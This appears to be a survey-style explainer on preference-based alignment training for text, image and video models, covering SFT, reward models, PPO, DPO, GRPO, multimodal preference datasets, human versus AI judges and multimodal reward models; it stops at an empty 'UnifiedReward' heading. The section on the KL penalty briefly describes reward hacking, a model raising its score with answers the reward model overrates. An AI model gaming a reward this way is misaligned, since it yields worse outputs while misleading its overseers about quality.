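# Preference-based alignment training for text, image and video models, and the open frameworks for it

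## How multimodal models are built, and how preference training works in text

Preference-based alignment is a family of methods for training an AI model on comparisons. People, or another model in their place, choose the better of two outputs for the same prompt. Training then makes outputs like the better one more likely. The methods developed alongside language models, which take text and produce text. Developers now also apply them to models that take images or video as input, and to models that produce images, video or sound. Researchers call each kind of data, such as text or video, a modality.

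Alignment in this sense covers both helpfulness, such as following an instruction or describing a picture correctly, and safety, especially declining dangerous requests. The methods for both come from work on text models. How well they transfer to multimodal models depends on how developers build those models and on what the training losses compute.

### Three kinds of model

A vision-language model (VLM) takes text together with images or video and answers in text. Its three parts are an image encoder, a projector and a backbone. The backbone is a language model first trained on text alone.

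A user might give a model a photograph of a kitchen shelf and ask, "How many cups are on the shelf?" The photograph starts as an array of numbers, height by width by three colour values (*Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?*, 2026). The image encoder divides it into small patches and produces one vector, a list of numbers, for each patch. A 32 by 32 grid of patches, for example, gives 1,024 vectors. Many models then merge neighbouring patches. Merging blocks of s by s patches divides the number of vectors by s squared (*Xiaomi-Lens-0 Technical Report*, 2026), so 2 by 2 blocks leave 256 vectors.

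The projector converts these vectors to the width the backbone needs. *VectraYX-Vision-1B* (2026) presents a small Spanish-language VLM for cybersecurity. The model's projector takes vectors of 1,152 numbers, widens them to 4,096 and then narrows them to the backbone's 2,048. It has about 13.1 million of the model's roughly 1.05 billion parameters, a little over one percent.

A language model represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a vector called an embedding. The projected patches join these embeddings in the model's input. In Qwen2.5-VL, a family of open VLMs from Alibaba, they are "simply put in the context of the language model" like any other embedding, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026). The question about the cups goes into the same context, and the backbone writes its answer one token at a time. *CWCD* (2026), a paper on generating chest X-ray reports, describes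 the input at each step as the image vectors, the prompt and the text written so far. If the model has already written "There are", the next token depends on the 256 image vectors, the question and those two words.

The order of training can affect how a multimodal model later behaves. The developers of VectraYX-Vision-1B took a backbone already trained on about 65 billion tokens of text and at first trained only the projector. For Qwen2.5-VL, Alibaba first trained the image encoder to match images with captions, then trained all three parts together on questions about images, and then adapted the model to long videos. In both cases the backbone started with behavior learned from text, which in a chat model may include refusing certain requests.

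Video goes through the same pipeline with many more patches, and the computation needed for attention (how a transformer relates tokens to one another) grows with the square of the number of tokens. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to reduce that number. Kimi K2.5 averages patches across consecutive frames. InternVL-3.5 uses 256 tokens for a detailed region and 64 for background.

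An and colleagues call the encoder-projector-backbone design "late fusion". They distinguish it from designs that inject image features into the backbone's intermediate layers and from single transformers that handle all modalities from the start. The boundaries are not sharp. An and colleagues place Qwen2.5-VL in the intermediate-layer group, but *A failure of Imagination* describes the model's patch vectors as entering at the input, as in late fusion.

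A generation model produces images, video or audio, usually from a text prompt. The common methods are diffusion and flow matching, and both train a network to undo noise. In diffusion the network typically predicts the noise that the developers mixed into a training image. In flow matching it predicts a direction of travel between image and noise. The straight-line version is the easiest to write down:

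mixture = (1 − t) · image + t · noise

Here t runs from 0 (a clean image) to 1 (pure noise). The network receives the mixture, the value of t and the prompt, and is trained to predict noise − image. For a single pixel with image value 0.8, noise value −0.4 and t = 0.5, the mixture is 0.2 and the target is −1.2. Going back from t = 0.5 to t = 0 subtracts 0.5 times the target, which gives 0.2 − 0.5 · (−1.2) = 0.8, the original pixel value.

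To generate a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, with no original image to recover. Many images could match that noise, and the network's output is an average over them, so removing all the noise in one step would produce a blurry picture. The program instead takes a small step, runs the network again on the result, and repeats this until a picture emerges. The whole sequence of steps is called the denoising trajectory.

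Most of this happens on a compressed version of the picture. Video generators first use an autoencoder, a network that compresses pixels into a smaller array and can expand that array back into pixels. Wan2.2, an open video generator cited by An and colleagues, combines such an autoencoder with flow matching to save memory on long clips.

*Align Anything* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) defines an any-to-any model as one that accepts input and produces output in any modality. An and colleagues list fifteen models whose input and output modalities match, but none covers text, images, audio and video together. Nine of the fifteen turn every modality into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so the model predicts a piece of an image just as it predicts a piece of a word. This is simple, but the conversion loses fine detail, and generating an image as thousands of tokens in sequence is slow. The developers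 of Emu3.5 looked for a faster decoder because generating one picture this way took minutes. The other six models keep images or sound as continuous values inside a shared transformer.

### From example answers to a reward model

Preference training for text models uses example answers, then comparisons, then reinforcement learning. Earlier work used this method for summarisation. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, applied it to a broad range of customer requests.

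In all the losses, x is the prompt, y is an answer and y_t is its t-th token. The context c_t is the prompt plus the answer's tokens before y_t, and p is the probability that the model in training assigns. Logarithms are natural.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers:

SFT loss = − sum over t of log p(y_t | c_t)

The loss falls as the model assigns more probability to each token of the example. OpenAI used about 13,000 training prompts for this step, with answers from paid labelers. The SFT models began to overfit after one pass through the data, as measured by loss on held-out examples. Further passes still improved human ratings, so a model can get worse at predicting example answers while giving answers that people like more. OpenAI trained for sixteen passes.

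A comparison addresses the second goal directly, and it is often easier to collect than an expert's written answer. A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l (w for "wins", l for "loses"). OpenAI's labelers ranked between four and nine answers per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. They agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time, so a model of preferences has to allow for disagreement.

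The Bradley-Terry model does so by treating preference as a matter of probability. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the chance of y_w winning depends on the difference in scores:

P(y_w beats y_l) = exp(r(x, y_w)) / (exp(r(x, y_w)) + exp(r(x, y_l))) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50 percent, a lead of 1 gives about 73 percent and a lead of 2 about 88 percent. Adding the same constant to every answer's score leaves these probabilities unchanged. The model also makes the strong assumption that one number per answer is enough. If people on the whole prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce those preferences.

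A reward model is a network that estimates these scores from data. Developers usually start from the SFT model, replace its word-predicting output layer with one that gives a single number, and train on the pairs:

reward-model loss = − average over pairs of log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

The loss is small when the preferred answer scores well above the rejected one. OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for its 175-billion-parameter language model, because training a reward model of the larger size could be unstable.

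### The penalty for drifting, and PPO

With a reward model in hand, the obvious next step is to train the language model for high scores. Taken alone this goes wrong. The reward model has learned from a limited range of answers, and a language model in search of high scores will find unusual answers that it overrates. This is reward hacking: the score goes up and the quality does not. The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the SFT model. Write p_ref for its probabilities and define the log-ratio of an answer:

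h(y) = log p(y | x) − log p_ref(y | x)

A log-ratio of 0 means that training has left the answer's probability where it was. The objective to maximise is then:

average of r(x, y) − β · average of h(y)

Both averages are taken over answers that the model samples. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, and β sets how heavily it is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the model near the answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety.

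The right penalty strength depends on the reward model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) generally used a penalty coefficient of β = 0.05 but found that a lower value, 0.0325, worked better with reward models of 70 billion parameters. This fits earlier findings that better reward models are harder to exploit. Some recent work drops the penalty altogether, as *AgentMath* (2025) did for mathematical problems to encourage exploration. When a program can check the answer, there are fewer scoring errors to exploit, so dropping the penalty does not carry over easily to matters of taste or safety.

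Sampling an answer is a chain of discrete choices, and one cannot differentiate the score through it. Reinforcement learning gets around this by raising the probability of choices that turned out well. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard algorithm, comes from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. It had nothing to do with language at first. In its application to text each token is an action, and each complete answer is an episode. PPO maximises the average over tokens of:

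min( ρ_t · A_t , clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_t )

The ratio ρ_t is p(y_t | c_t) divided by the probability the model assigned to the same token when it sampled the answer. The function clip keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, commonly 0.8 and 1.2. The advantage A_t measures how much better the outcome after this token was than expected. With these common limits, raising the token's probability increases the objective only up to a 20 percent rise if A_t is positive, and lowering it increases the objective only up to a 20 percent fall if A_t is negative. Because the objective takes the minimum, clipping does not reduce the penalty for moving the probability in the wrong direction.

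"Than expected" requires an expectation, and PPO trains a second network, the value model V, to supply it. For each token one computes the surprise

δ_t = r_t + γ · V(c_(t+1)) − V(c_t)

and adds up the later surprises with shrinking weights:

A_t = δ_t + (γλ) · δ_(t+1) + (γλ)² · δ_(t+2) + …

Here γ discounts later rewards and λ controls how far ahead the sum effectively extends. The reward r_t is the drift penalty for token t, which is −β times its log-ratio. For the last token, r_t also includes the reward model's score.

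Clipping made a large difference in Schulman and colleagues' tests on seven simulated robotics tasks, which were scored on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result. Clipping at ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. Without clipping or a KL penalty, the average was −0.39, worse than a random policy. The best variant with a KL penalty instead of clipping averaged 0.74. Language training normally uses both. Clipping limits each update relative to the model that generated the samples, while the KL penalty limits the total distance from the reference model.

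PPO takes a lot of memory and compute because it uses four networks (the model in training, the reference model, the reward model and the value model), and the value model is typically about as large as the model in training. OpenAI also found that PPO training made its models worse on some public language benchmarks, so it mixed pretraining text back into the training to counter the decline.

### DPO: the same objective without sampling

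Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the penalised objective has an exact solution. For any score r, the best model is

p*(y | x) = p_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute that sum in practice. But the equation also works backwards, and gives the score in terms of the model:

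r(x, y) = β · (log p*(y | x) − log p_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the awkward term with Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model itself, direct preference optimisation (DPO):

DPO loss = − average over pairs of log σ( β · (h(y_w) − h(y_l)) )

For each preference pair, training requires the log-probabilities of two fixed answers under two models. It uses no separate reward model, value model or sampling.

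Suppose β = 0.1 and, after some training, the log-ratio is +2 for the preferred answer and −1 for the rejected one. The preferred answer is now about 7.4 times as probable as under the reference model, and the rejected answer about 0.37 times as probable. The scaled margin is 0.1 · (2 − (−1)) = 0.3, so the loss is −log σ(0.3) ≈ −log 0.574 ≈ 0.554. At the start of training, when both log-ratios were 0, the loss was log 2, about 0.693. The large shift in probabilities has therefore lowered the loss only modestly. To reduce the loss to 0.1 at this β, the gap between the log-ratios would have to grow from 3 to about 22.5.

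Training scales each update by how wrong the model still is about the pair. This weight, σ of the negative margin, is 0.5 at the start and about 0.43 in the example. When Rafailov and colleagues left it out, the language model could degenerate.

The example also shows a weakness of DPO, which is that its loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 and −4 give the same loss as +2 and −1. Training can therefore reduce the loss while the preferred answer becomes less likely than before, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls faster. The loss also doesn't determine which other answers gain the probability that both have lost.

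Rafailov and colleagues report that DPO matched or beat PPO at sentiment control, summarisation and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Their recipe assumes that the answers in the preference pairs come from the reference model. If the answers come from elsewhere, Rafailov and colleagues advise first fine-tuning the reference model on the preferred ones.

### GRPO: comparison within a group

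Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) goes back to sampling but drops the value model. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, point out that the reward model usually scores only the finished answer, which makes it hard to train a value model that is accurate at every token. GRPO instead samples a group of G answers to the same prompt (each sampled answer is a rollout), scores them all and takes the group as its own yardstick:

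A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Every token of answer i receives the same advantage A_i. The method then maximises, averaged over the tokens of each answer and over the G answers:

min( ρ_(i,t) · A_i , clip(ρ_(i,t), 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_i ) − β · D_(i,t)

The first part comes from PPO. D_(i,t) is the drift penalty for the t-th token of answer i. GRPO puts this penalty in the loss rather than the reward. Shao and colleagues estimate it as u − log u − 1, where u is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the current model's. The estimate is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise.

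If four answers have rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. The advantages are therefore +1, −1, −1 and +1, so training raises the probability of the first and last answers and lowers that of the middle two. This calculation divides by G, the number of answers, to get the standard deviation, as Sharma, Mehta and Raina (2025) do in *RLHF*. Dividing by G − 1, as many statistics packages do, gives advantages of about ±0.87. *OR Else* (2026) lists the choice of divisor among the things the estimate depends on.

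Rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0 give the single success an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58, so a rare success counts for more. If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the group provides no signal about which answers to favour. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. DAPO, a later variant, discards prompts on which no sampled answer succeeds, according to *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

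Shao and colleagues sampled 64 answers per question with β = 0.04. Accuracy rose from 46.8 to 51.7 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 82.9 to 88.2 percent on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems.

The name "GRPO" now covers several losses, so two papers that report using it may describe different training methods. The original formula averages within each answer first, so in a group with one answer of 100 tokens and one of 300, a token in the short answer weighs three times as much as one in the long answer. *PrAg-PO* (2026) gives all tokens equal weight and notes that most reinforcement-learning libraries now do the same. Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation.

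GRPO's rewards can come from any source, so it is also not preference training by definition. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes two rounds of GRPO in the DeepSeek-R1 pipeline. The earlier round used rule-based rewards for correct answers, proper format and consistent language, and the later round added reward models trained on preferences for helpfulness and safety.

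### What the losses leave open

Shao and colleagues show that the gradients of SFT, DPO, PPO and GRPO have the same basic form. Each method raises or lowers the log-probability of output tokens, and the methods differ in where the outputs come from and how much weight each token gets. For SFT the weight is always 1. Neither x nor y has to consist of words. The formulas stay the same if the context c_t contains, for example, 256 vectors from a photograph of a shelf. Ji and colleagues accordingly call PPO and DPO "modality-agnostic".

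That is true of the algebra, but it leaves three choices to whoever applies it:

- What people compare. Two videos can differ in motion, sharpness and faithfulness to the prompt all at once, and a preference pair records only a single "better".
- Who judges. Ji and colleagues had ten annotators compare 100 pairs for each of eight tasks. Agreement was 73.2 percent for text alone and between 58.7 and 63.2 percent for the seven tasks that involved images, video or audio. A reward model trained on such labels learns from a noisier signal.
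- How to compute the probability of an output. For text, log p(y | x) is the sum of the token log-probabilities, which the model produces anyway, and the same holds for an any-to-any model that writes images as tokens. A diffusion or flow model gives a denoising direction at each step and no ready probability for the finished picture, so DPO and GRPO need a substitute built from the denoising trajectory.

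## What people compare when answers involve images, video or sound

A multimodal preference is a judgement about which of two outputs better answers a prompt, where the prompt, the outputs or both include images, video or sound. It has the same form as a preference about text, but the judge usually has more qualities to weigh.

An annotator might compare two clips generated from the prompt "a dog catches a red ball on the beach". Clip A follows the prompt better because the ball is red, but the ball passes through the dog's jaw. Clip B has more natural motion, but the ball is blue. An annotator who may only answer "A" or "B" has to decide how bad a wrong colour is compared with an impossible catch, and two careful annotators can decide differently. The training label doesn't record whether colour or motion decided the choice. VLM answers raise the same problem, since one description of a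 photograph may be accurate but dull, while another reads well but mentions an object that isn't there.

Preferring whichever output wins on more qualities can produce a cycle. Suppose three clips with sound are ranked from best to worst on three qualities. The order is A, B, C on faithfulness to the prompt; B, C, A on motion; and C, A, B on sound. Then A beats B on two of the three qualities, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. The Bradley-Terry model cannot reproduce such a cycle.

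### Rankings, corrections and scores

The simplest method is to ask people to judge the whole answer. For LLaVA-RLHF, an early dataset for VLMs from 2023, crowdworkers compared two answers to a question about an image. According to *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024), they had to choose the answer that better matched the image and had fewer hallucinations (claims that the image does not support).

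RLHF-V, also from 2023, instead asked annotators to correct the mistakes in a model's answer. The corrected text becomes the preferred answer and the original becomes the rejected one. If the model wrote "There are five cups on the shelf" and the annotator changed "five" to "four", the words "There are" have the same context in both answers. Their log-ratios therefore cancel in the DPO loss, and the training signal comes from the corrected word and the words after it. This makes corrections an efficient way to teach facts, but they give little information about which of two quite different answers people would rather read. Some developers do the reverse and damage a good answer to get a rejected one.

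Annotators can also judge each quality separately. For *Dual-IPO* (2025), they ranked each pair of generated videos on how well they matched the text, how smoothly things moved and how realistic they looked. In the dog example, A would win on matching the text and B on motion. If training needs a single reward, the developer still has to combine the verdicts, but now sets the weights and can change them later.

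All of these methods also work with an AI model as the judge. VLFeedback (2023) collected answers from 12 VLMs and used GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, to judge them. GPT-4V was one of the 12, so it also judged its own answers. RLAIF-V (2024) used two other models as judges.

### The main datasets

Human-labelled datasets for vision-language models were small before 2025. The survey *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (2025) lists 10,000 examples for LLaVA-RLHF and 1,400 for RLHF-V, compared with 80,000 for VLFeedback and 83,000 for RLAIF-V, both labelled by AI. All four datasets were built to reduce hallucination.

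Image generation had more human data. Ji and colleagues describe two collections that they later used for evaluation: 137,000 expert comparisons used to train the ImageReward scoring model, and 798,000 comparisons in Human Preference Dataset v2, which covers real photographs and images from nine generators. They took some of the prompts for their own dataset from Pick-a-Pic, another collection of human preferences between generated images.

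Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) built a much larger human-labelled set for VLMs in *MM-RLHF*. They started with 10 million questions, grouped them by image similarity and sampled about 30,000, including 4,235 about videos and 1,999 about safety. Strong models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the answers. More than 50 annotators then scored each answer for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, ranked the answers and explained the ranking. This produced over 120,000 comparisons in two months. Questions that called for long answers took an annotator more than eight minutes each on average, which comes to at least 1,270 hours for the 9,575 questions of that kind.

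When all the answers to a question were equally poor, the MM-RLHF annotators wrote a correct one. When all were equally good, they added deliberate errors to a copy of one to create a rejected answer. Some pairs in MM-RLHF therefore record a correction or a planted mistake rather than a choice between two model outputs.

*Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used 12 video generators to produce 108,000 clips from 16,000 prompts, then matched clips from different generators to form 182,000 pairs. For each pair, three annotators chose the better clip or a tie on visual quality, motion quality and match with the text. When they disagreed, a fourth person decided. This gives a clean label but loses the information that the pair was hard to judge.

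The same annotators also gave every clip a score from 1 to 5, so Liu and colleagues could test which kind of label works better. A reward model trained on the comparisons picked the human favourite in 72.6 percent of the pairs that had a winner, compared with 70.2 percent for one trained on the scores. Liu and colleagues say the gap arises because annotators can often see a difference between two clips they gave the same score.

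Preference data for generation models also goes out of date. Liu and colleagues built a new dataset partly because the older ones contained short, low-resolution clips with glitches that newer generators rarely produce. *FIRM-Video* (2026) describes a more recent dataset with about 90,000 scores for 29,348 videos from more than 20 generators, including Sora 2 and Veo 3. The scores for following instructions and for the coherence of the depicted world spread over the whole scale, but those for perceptual quality cluster near the top. Most of these clips look good, so comparing them on looks alone now separates them less well.

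### The align-anything-200k dataset

In 2024, Ji and colleagues published align-anything-200k, a dataset of 200,000 annotated preferences intended to cover every combination of input and output types. They took prompts from 24 existing datasets, rewrote them with the help of AI models, and collected outputs from 27 models for eight tasks.

For every task, an output should follow the prompt, obey the logical and physical rules of the scene, and be rich in information. Other criteria depend on the kind of output. The table lists them together with the results of the agreement test, in which ten annotators compared 100 pairs per task.

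| Task | Additional criteria | Agreement, choice only | Agreement with language feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text to text | clarity | 73.2% ± 2.1 | 74.1% ± 1.2 |
| Text and image to text | clarity | 62.5% ± 7.3 | 70.5% ± 3.4 |
| Text to image | aesthetics | 63.2% ± 6.3 | 69.2% ± 2.2 |
| Text and image to text and image | clarity, aesthetics, consistency between text and image | 62.7% ± 7.7 | 68.3% ± 2.1 |
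| Text and video to text | clarity | 62.1% ± 5.7 | 67.2% ± 1.8 |
| Text to video | aesthetics, smooth transitions, coherent content, natural motion | 60.8% ± 4.6 | 65.8% ± 1.2 |
| Text and audio to text | clarity | 61.8% ± 6.9 | 68.6% ± 2.4 |
| Text to audio | aesthetics, consistent sound | 58.7% ± 5.8 | 64.3% ± 1.7 |

People and AI models together scored each output from 0 to 3 on each criterion and gave a written reason for the score. They also wrote language feedback on each output, consisting of a critique of its strengths and weaknesses and a suggestion for improving it. GPT-4o helped with text and images, and Gemini 1.5 Pro helped with video and audio.

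Ji and colleagues give no formula for agreement, which they call human preference agreement in one place and consistency between the dataset and human preferences in another. If it is the chance that two annotators choose the same output, coin flips would give 50 percent. Suppose also that each annotator independently makes the more common choice with probability q, so two annotators agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². The 73.2 percent for text then corresponds to a q of about 0.84, and the 62.5 percent for questions about images corresponds to 0.75. Under these assumptions, about one label in six goes against the majority for text, compared with one in four for questions about images.

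Language feedback raised agreement by 5 to 8 points on the seven multimodal tasks and by 0.9 points on text, but the ± ranges, which Ji and colleagues don't define, overlap in all eight rows. They also don't specify whether each annotator wrote a critique or read a shared one. Reading the same critique before choosing could pull annotators towards the same answer, whether or not that answer was right. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their 45 annotators lacked diversity, so high agreement among them might not extend to other people.

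### Human judges and AI judges

Zhang and colleagues argue against replacing human annotators with AI judges for VLMs, even though human annotation is expensive at eight minutes a question. They asked GPT-4o to choose the better answer in 170 pairs from their own dataset, and it agreed with the human ranking on 74 percent of them. Among questions with several pairs, it got every pair right for only half.

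This test treats the human ranking as correct by definition, so the 74 percent figure measures agreement with one group of people. OpenAI's labelers agreed with one another at about the same rate on text. Finding out whether people are the better judges would require a second group to rank the same pairs without seeing the first group's labels.

Agreement also varied widely by question type, though there were only ten questions of each type. GPT-4o matched the human choice on 95 percent of pairs with long answers, 80 percent for video, 72 percent for safety, 69 percent for multiple choice and 56 percent for short answers. Zhang and colleagues argue that AI judges miss subtle differences between answers, but GPT-4o agreed with people most on the long answers, which took people a lot of time.

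Their examples of flawed questions are better evidence for using human judges. In one, the task is to calculate the length of a side in a geometric figure, but the question doesn't give enough information. Two models calculated an answer anyway, and GPT-4o ranked one of these wrong answers first. The human annotators noticed that the problem couldn't be solved and said so in their ranking.

Zhang and colleagues also compared how the two kinds of feedback affect training. They sampled eight answers per question from a VLM with 7 billion parameters and had various automatic judges rank them. Training on the resulting pairs helped much less than training on the human-labelled pairs. However, the answers in the human-labelled pairs also came from larger and stronger models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback. On hard multiple-choice questions, the small model sometimes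 got all eight answers wrong, so no judge, human or AI, could have picked a correct one.

For image generation, *Multimodal Large Language Model is a Human-Aligned Annotator for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) comes to the opposite conclusion. Its dataset, VisionPrefer, consists of preferences from GPT-4 Vision, and the paper reports that these labels resemble human ones and take far less time and labour to produce. The two results can both be true, because judging how well a picture fits its prompt is a different task from noticing that a geometry question has no answer. Both also concern judges from 2024 or earlier, so they can't show how well current models would do.

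Ji and colleagues found that AI judges could partly replace people on some modality-specific criteria, but agreed with human judges less when a task involved more than text.

### Learning from language feedback

A preference label records which answer was preferred, but not why. A written critique can explain what is wrong with an answer, but it is harder to train on because the losses for preference training need pairs or scores.

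*DRESS* (Chen, Sikka and colleagues, 2024) used feedback on individual answers instead of comparisons between pairs. GPT-4 gave each of a VLM's answers a score from 1 to 4, a critique of five to seven words and a suggestion for improvement. It worked from human-written captions and the positions of objects, without seeing the pictures, so it could only catch errors about things that the captions or positions covered. The VLM then learned to produce each answer, good or bad, when given its score and critique. When using the trained model, Chen and colleagues put the top score and a favourable critique into the prompt, and the model produced the kind of answer that went with them in training.

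Ji and colleagues use critiques to make new preference pairs, so that DPO and PPO work as before. They call the method learning from language feedback. It builds on Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which a text model criticises and revises its own answers. It has four steps:

1. Train a feedback model by supervised fine-tuning. Its input is a prompt x and an output y, and its target is the language feedback c from the dataset.
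2. Let the model that is to be improved answer a prompt. This gives the original output y.
3. Let the feedback model criticise y, add its suggestions to the prompt, and let the first model answer again. This gives the revision y*.
4. Treat y* as the preferred output and y as the rejected one. Train on these pairs with DPO, or train a reward model on them and use PPO.

Suppose a user asks how many cups are on a shelf, and the model answers with three sentences that mention five cups and a kettle. The feedback model corrects the count to four, notes that there is no kettle, and recommends giving the number first. The first model then revises its answer to "Four cups." This produces a pair of answers from the same model, one short and correct and the other long and wrong.

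Ji and colleagues describe no check that the revision is better, so the label in the last step is an assumption. Their ablation, which removed one part of the method, gives some idea of how often that assumption holds. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro compared revised outputs with the originals on prompts held out of training. With the feedback model, the revision won 57.8 percent of the time for questions about images, 64.5 percent for audio, 63.8 percent for video, 56.9 percent for image generation and 67.2 percent for mixed text and images. So for image generation, about 43 percent of the revisions lost or tied. If the training pairs are similar, many of them have the wrong label or no clear winner.

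When the original model criticised its own answers instead, its revisions won between 33.4 and 47.5 percent of the time, so the trained feedback model is necessary. But GPT-4o and Gemini, the two judges, had also helped annotate the dataset, so some of the feedback model's advantage could come from having learned their preferences.

### The results and the "5.83 times" claim

In their main experiment, which covers five models and seven benchmarks, Ji and colleagues compared training on ordinary preference pairs from the dataset with training on the same number of pairs from language feedback. The next two tables show the change from the starting score, first for DPO and then for PPO. The benchmarks use different scales, so the changes are only comparable within a row. The last column, which Ji and colleagues do not report, divides the gain with language feedback by the gain with ordinary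 pairs.

| DPO: benchmark and model | Starting score | Ordinary pairs | Language feedback | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-Bench, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 90.03 | −1.83 | +7.33 | none |
| LLaVA-Bench, LLaVA-1.5-13B | 90.46 | +7.90 | +9.87 | 1.2 |
| MIA-Bench, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61.15 | +3.15 | +4.17 | 1.3 |
| MIA-Bench, LLaVA-1.5-13B | 70.34 | +0.38 | +5.09 | 13.4 |
| ImageReward, Chameleon-7B | −0.80 | +0.15 | +0.34 | 2.3 |
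| HPS v2, Chameleon-7B | 25.19 | +0.37 | +0.43 | 1.2 |
| InterleavedBench, Chameleon-7B | 1.63 | +0.02 | +0.07 | 3.5 |
| Video-ChatGPT, Qwen2-VL-7B | 3.01 | +0.02 | +0.28 | 14.0 |
| AIR-Bench, Qwen2-Audio-7B | 6.61 | +0.03 | +0.10 | 3.3 |

| PPO: benchmark and model | Ordinary pairs | Language feedback | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-Bench, LLaVA-1.5-7B | +2.64 | +8.73 | 3.3 |
| LLaVA-Bench, LLaVA-1.5-13B | +5.17 | +10.13 | 2.0 |
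| MIA-Bench, LLaVA-1.5-7B | +9.79 | +11.44 | 1.2 |
| MIA-Bench, LLaVA-1.5-13B | +6.23 | +9.92 | 1.6 |
| ImageReward, Chameleon-7B | +0.28 | +0.36 | 1.3 |
| HPS v2, Chameleon-7B | +0.37 | +0.52 | 1.4 |
| InterleavedBench, Chameleon-7B | −0.28 | +0.15 | none |
| Video-ChatGPT, Qwen2-VL-7B | +0.01 | +0.04 | 4.0 |
| AIR-Bench, Qwen2-Audio-7B | −0.12 | +0.02 | none |

Language feedback did better in all 18 comparisons and never made a model worse. This is fairly good evidence that the method helps, although some of the gains are tiny and Ji and colleagues give no error ranges for the scores.

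It is less clear whether the language itself helps. The ordinary pairs contain outputs from many different models, while the pairs from language feedback contain only outputs of the model in training, as DPO assumes. In a fairer baseline, an annotator would choose between two outputs sampled from that model. Ji and colleagues do not report such a test.

They also report that feedback models trained on language feedback still led to better results with DPO when there was only 25, 50 or 75 percent as much of it as ordinary labels. They conclude that a small amount of language feedback is worth more than many ordinary labels. This comparison is based on the number of labels and doesn't account for the time each one takes. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4 for their critiques because written feedback is much harder and more expensive to collect from people than rankings or scores.

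Ji and colleagues summarise the results as an average improvement of 5.83 times over the baseline, but do not state how they computed this figure. Simple averages of the ratios in the tables do not match it. The eight DPO ratios average 5.0, the seven PPO ratios average 2.1, and all fifteen average 3.7.

Whatever the exact formula, such an average depends mostly on the rows where ordinary training achieved almost nothing. The ratio of 14 for video comes from dividing 0.28 by 0.02, on a benchmark scored from 1 to 5. Because the published scores have only two decimals, the true gain behind "0.02" could be from 0.01 to 0.03, and the ratio from about 9 to 28. Without the video row and the 13.4 for MIA-Bench, the DPO average falls from 5.0 to 2.1.

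A ratio of gains is meaningless when the baseline method lowered the score. On LLaVA-Bench, the smaller LLaVA model lost 1.83 points with ordinary DPO and gained 7.33 with language feedback. This 9.16-point difference is the largest advantage for language feedback in either table, but the ratio is −4.0, and including it would lower the average ratio for DPO from 5.0 to 4.0.

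## Reward models that judge images and video

During training, a reward model judges each new output in place of human annotators. For images and video, it is usually a vision-language model (VLM) with a new output layer or new instructions.

### From pixels to a verdict

A reward model takes the photograph, the question and the answer as input when it judges an answer about a photograph, and the picture and the prompt when it judges a generated picture. In both cases the image is an input, and its pixels reach the backbone in the same way as in any other VLM.

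Video judges often receive only some of a clip's frames. *IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) gave general-purpose VLMs eight evenly spaced frames per clip, so a glitch that appears only between those frames cannot affect the judgment.

Some reward models output a single number and learn from preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, as text reward models do. *BaseReward* (2025) uses this loss for multimodal reward models, and *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model of this kind that takes text, images and video as input.

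Others read two outputs together and name the better one. This lets the model compare small details directly, but comparing every pair among ten candidates takes 45 passes, while scoring them separately takes ten. *WorldReasonBench* (2026) tested both approaches on generated video. The best pairwise judge agreed with people on 74.35 percent of pairs that had a winner, ahead of every judge that scored clips separately. The paper still recommends separate scores for training reward models, because those scores are better calibrated. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) combines the two approaches in a model that reads up to four candidates together and scores them all in one pass.

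A third kind of reward model writes out its reasoning before it judges. Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained one with GRPO in *Omni-Reward*. The model writes a critique of two outputs and then picks one, and the reward depends on whether its choice matches the label, so nobody has to write example critiques. On their own benchmark, this model chose correctly in 69.7 percent of pairs without ties, compared with 73.7 percent for their model that outputs a single score. The reasoning model used a different backbone and only 3 percent of the data, so the result doesn't show which kind is better.

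### UnifiedReward

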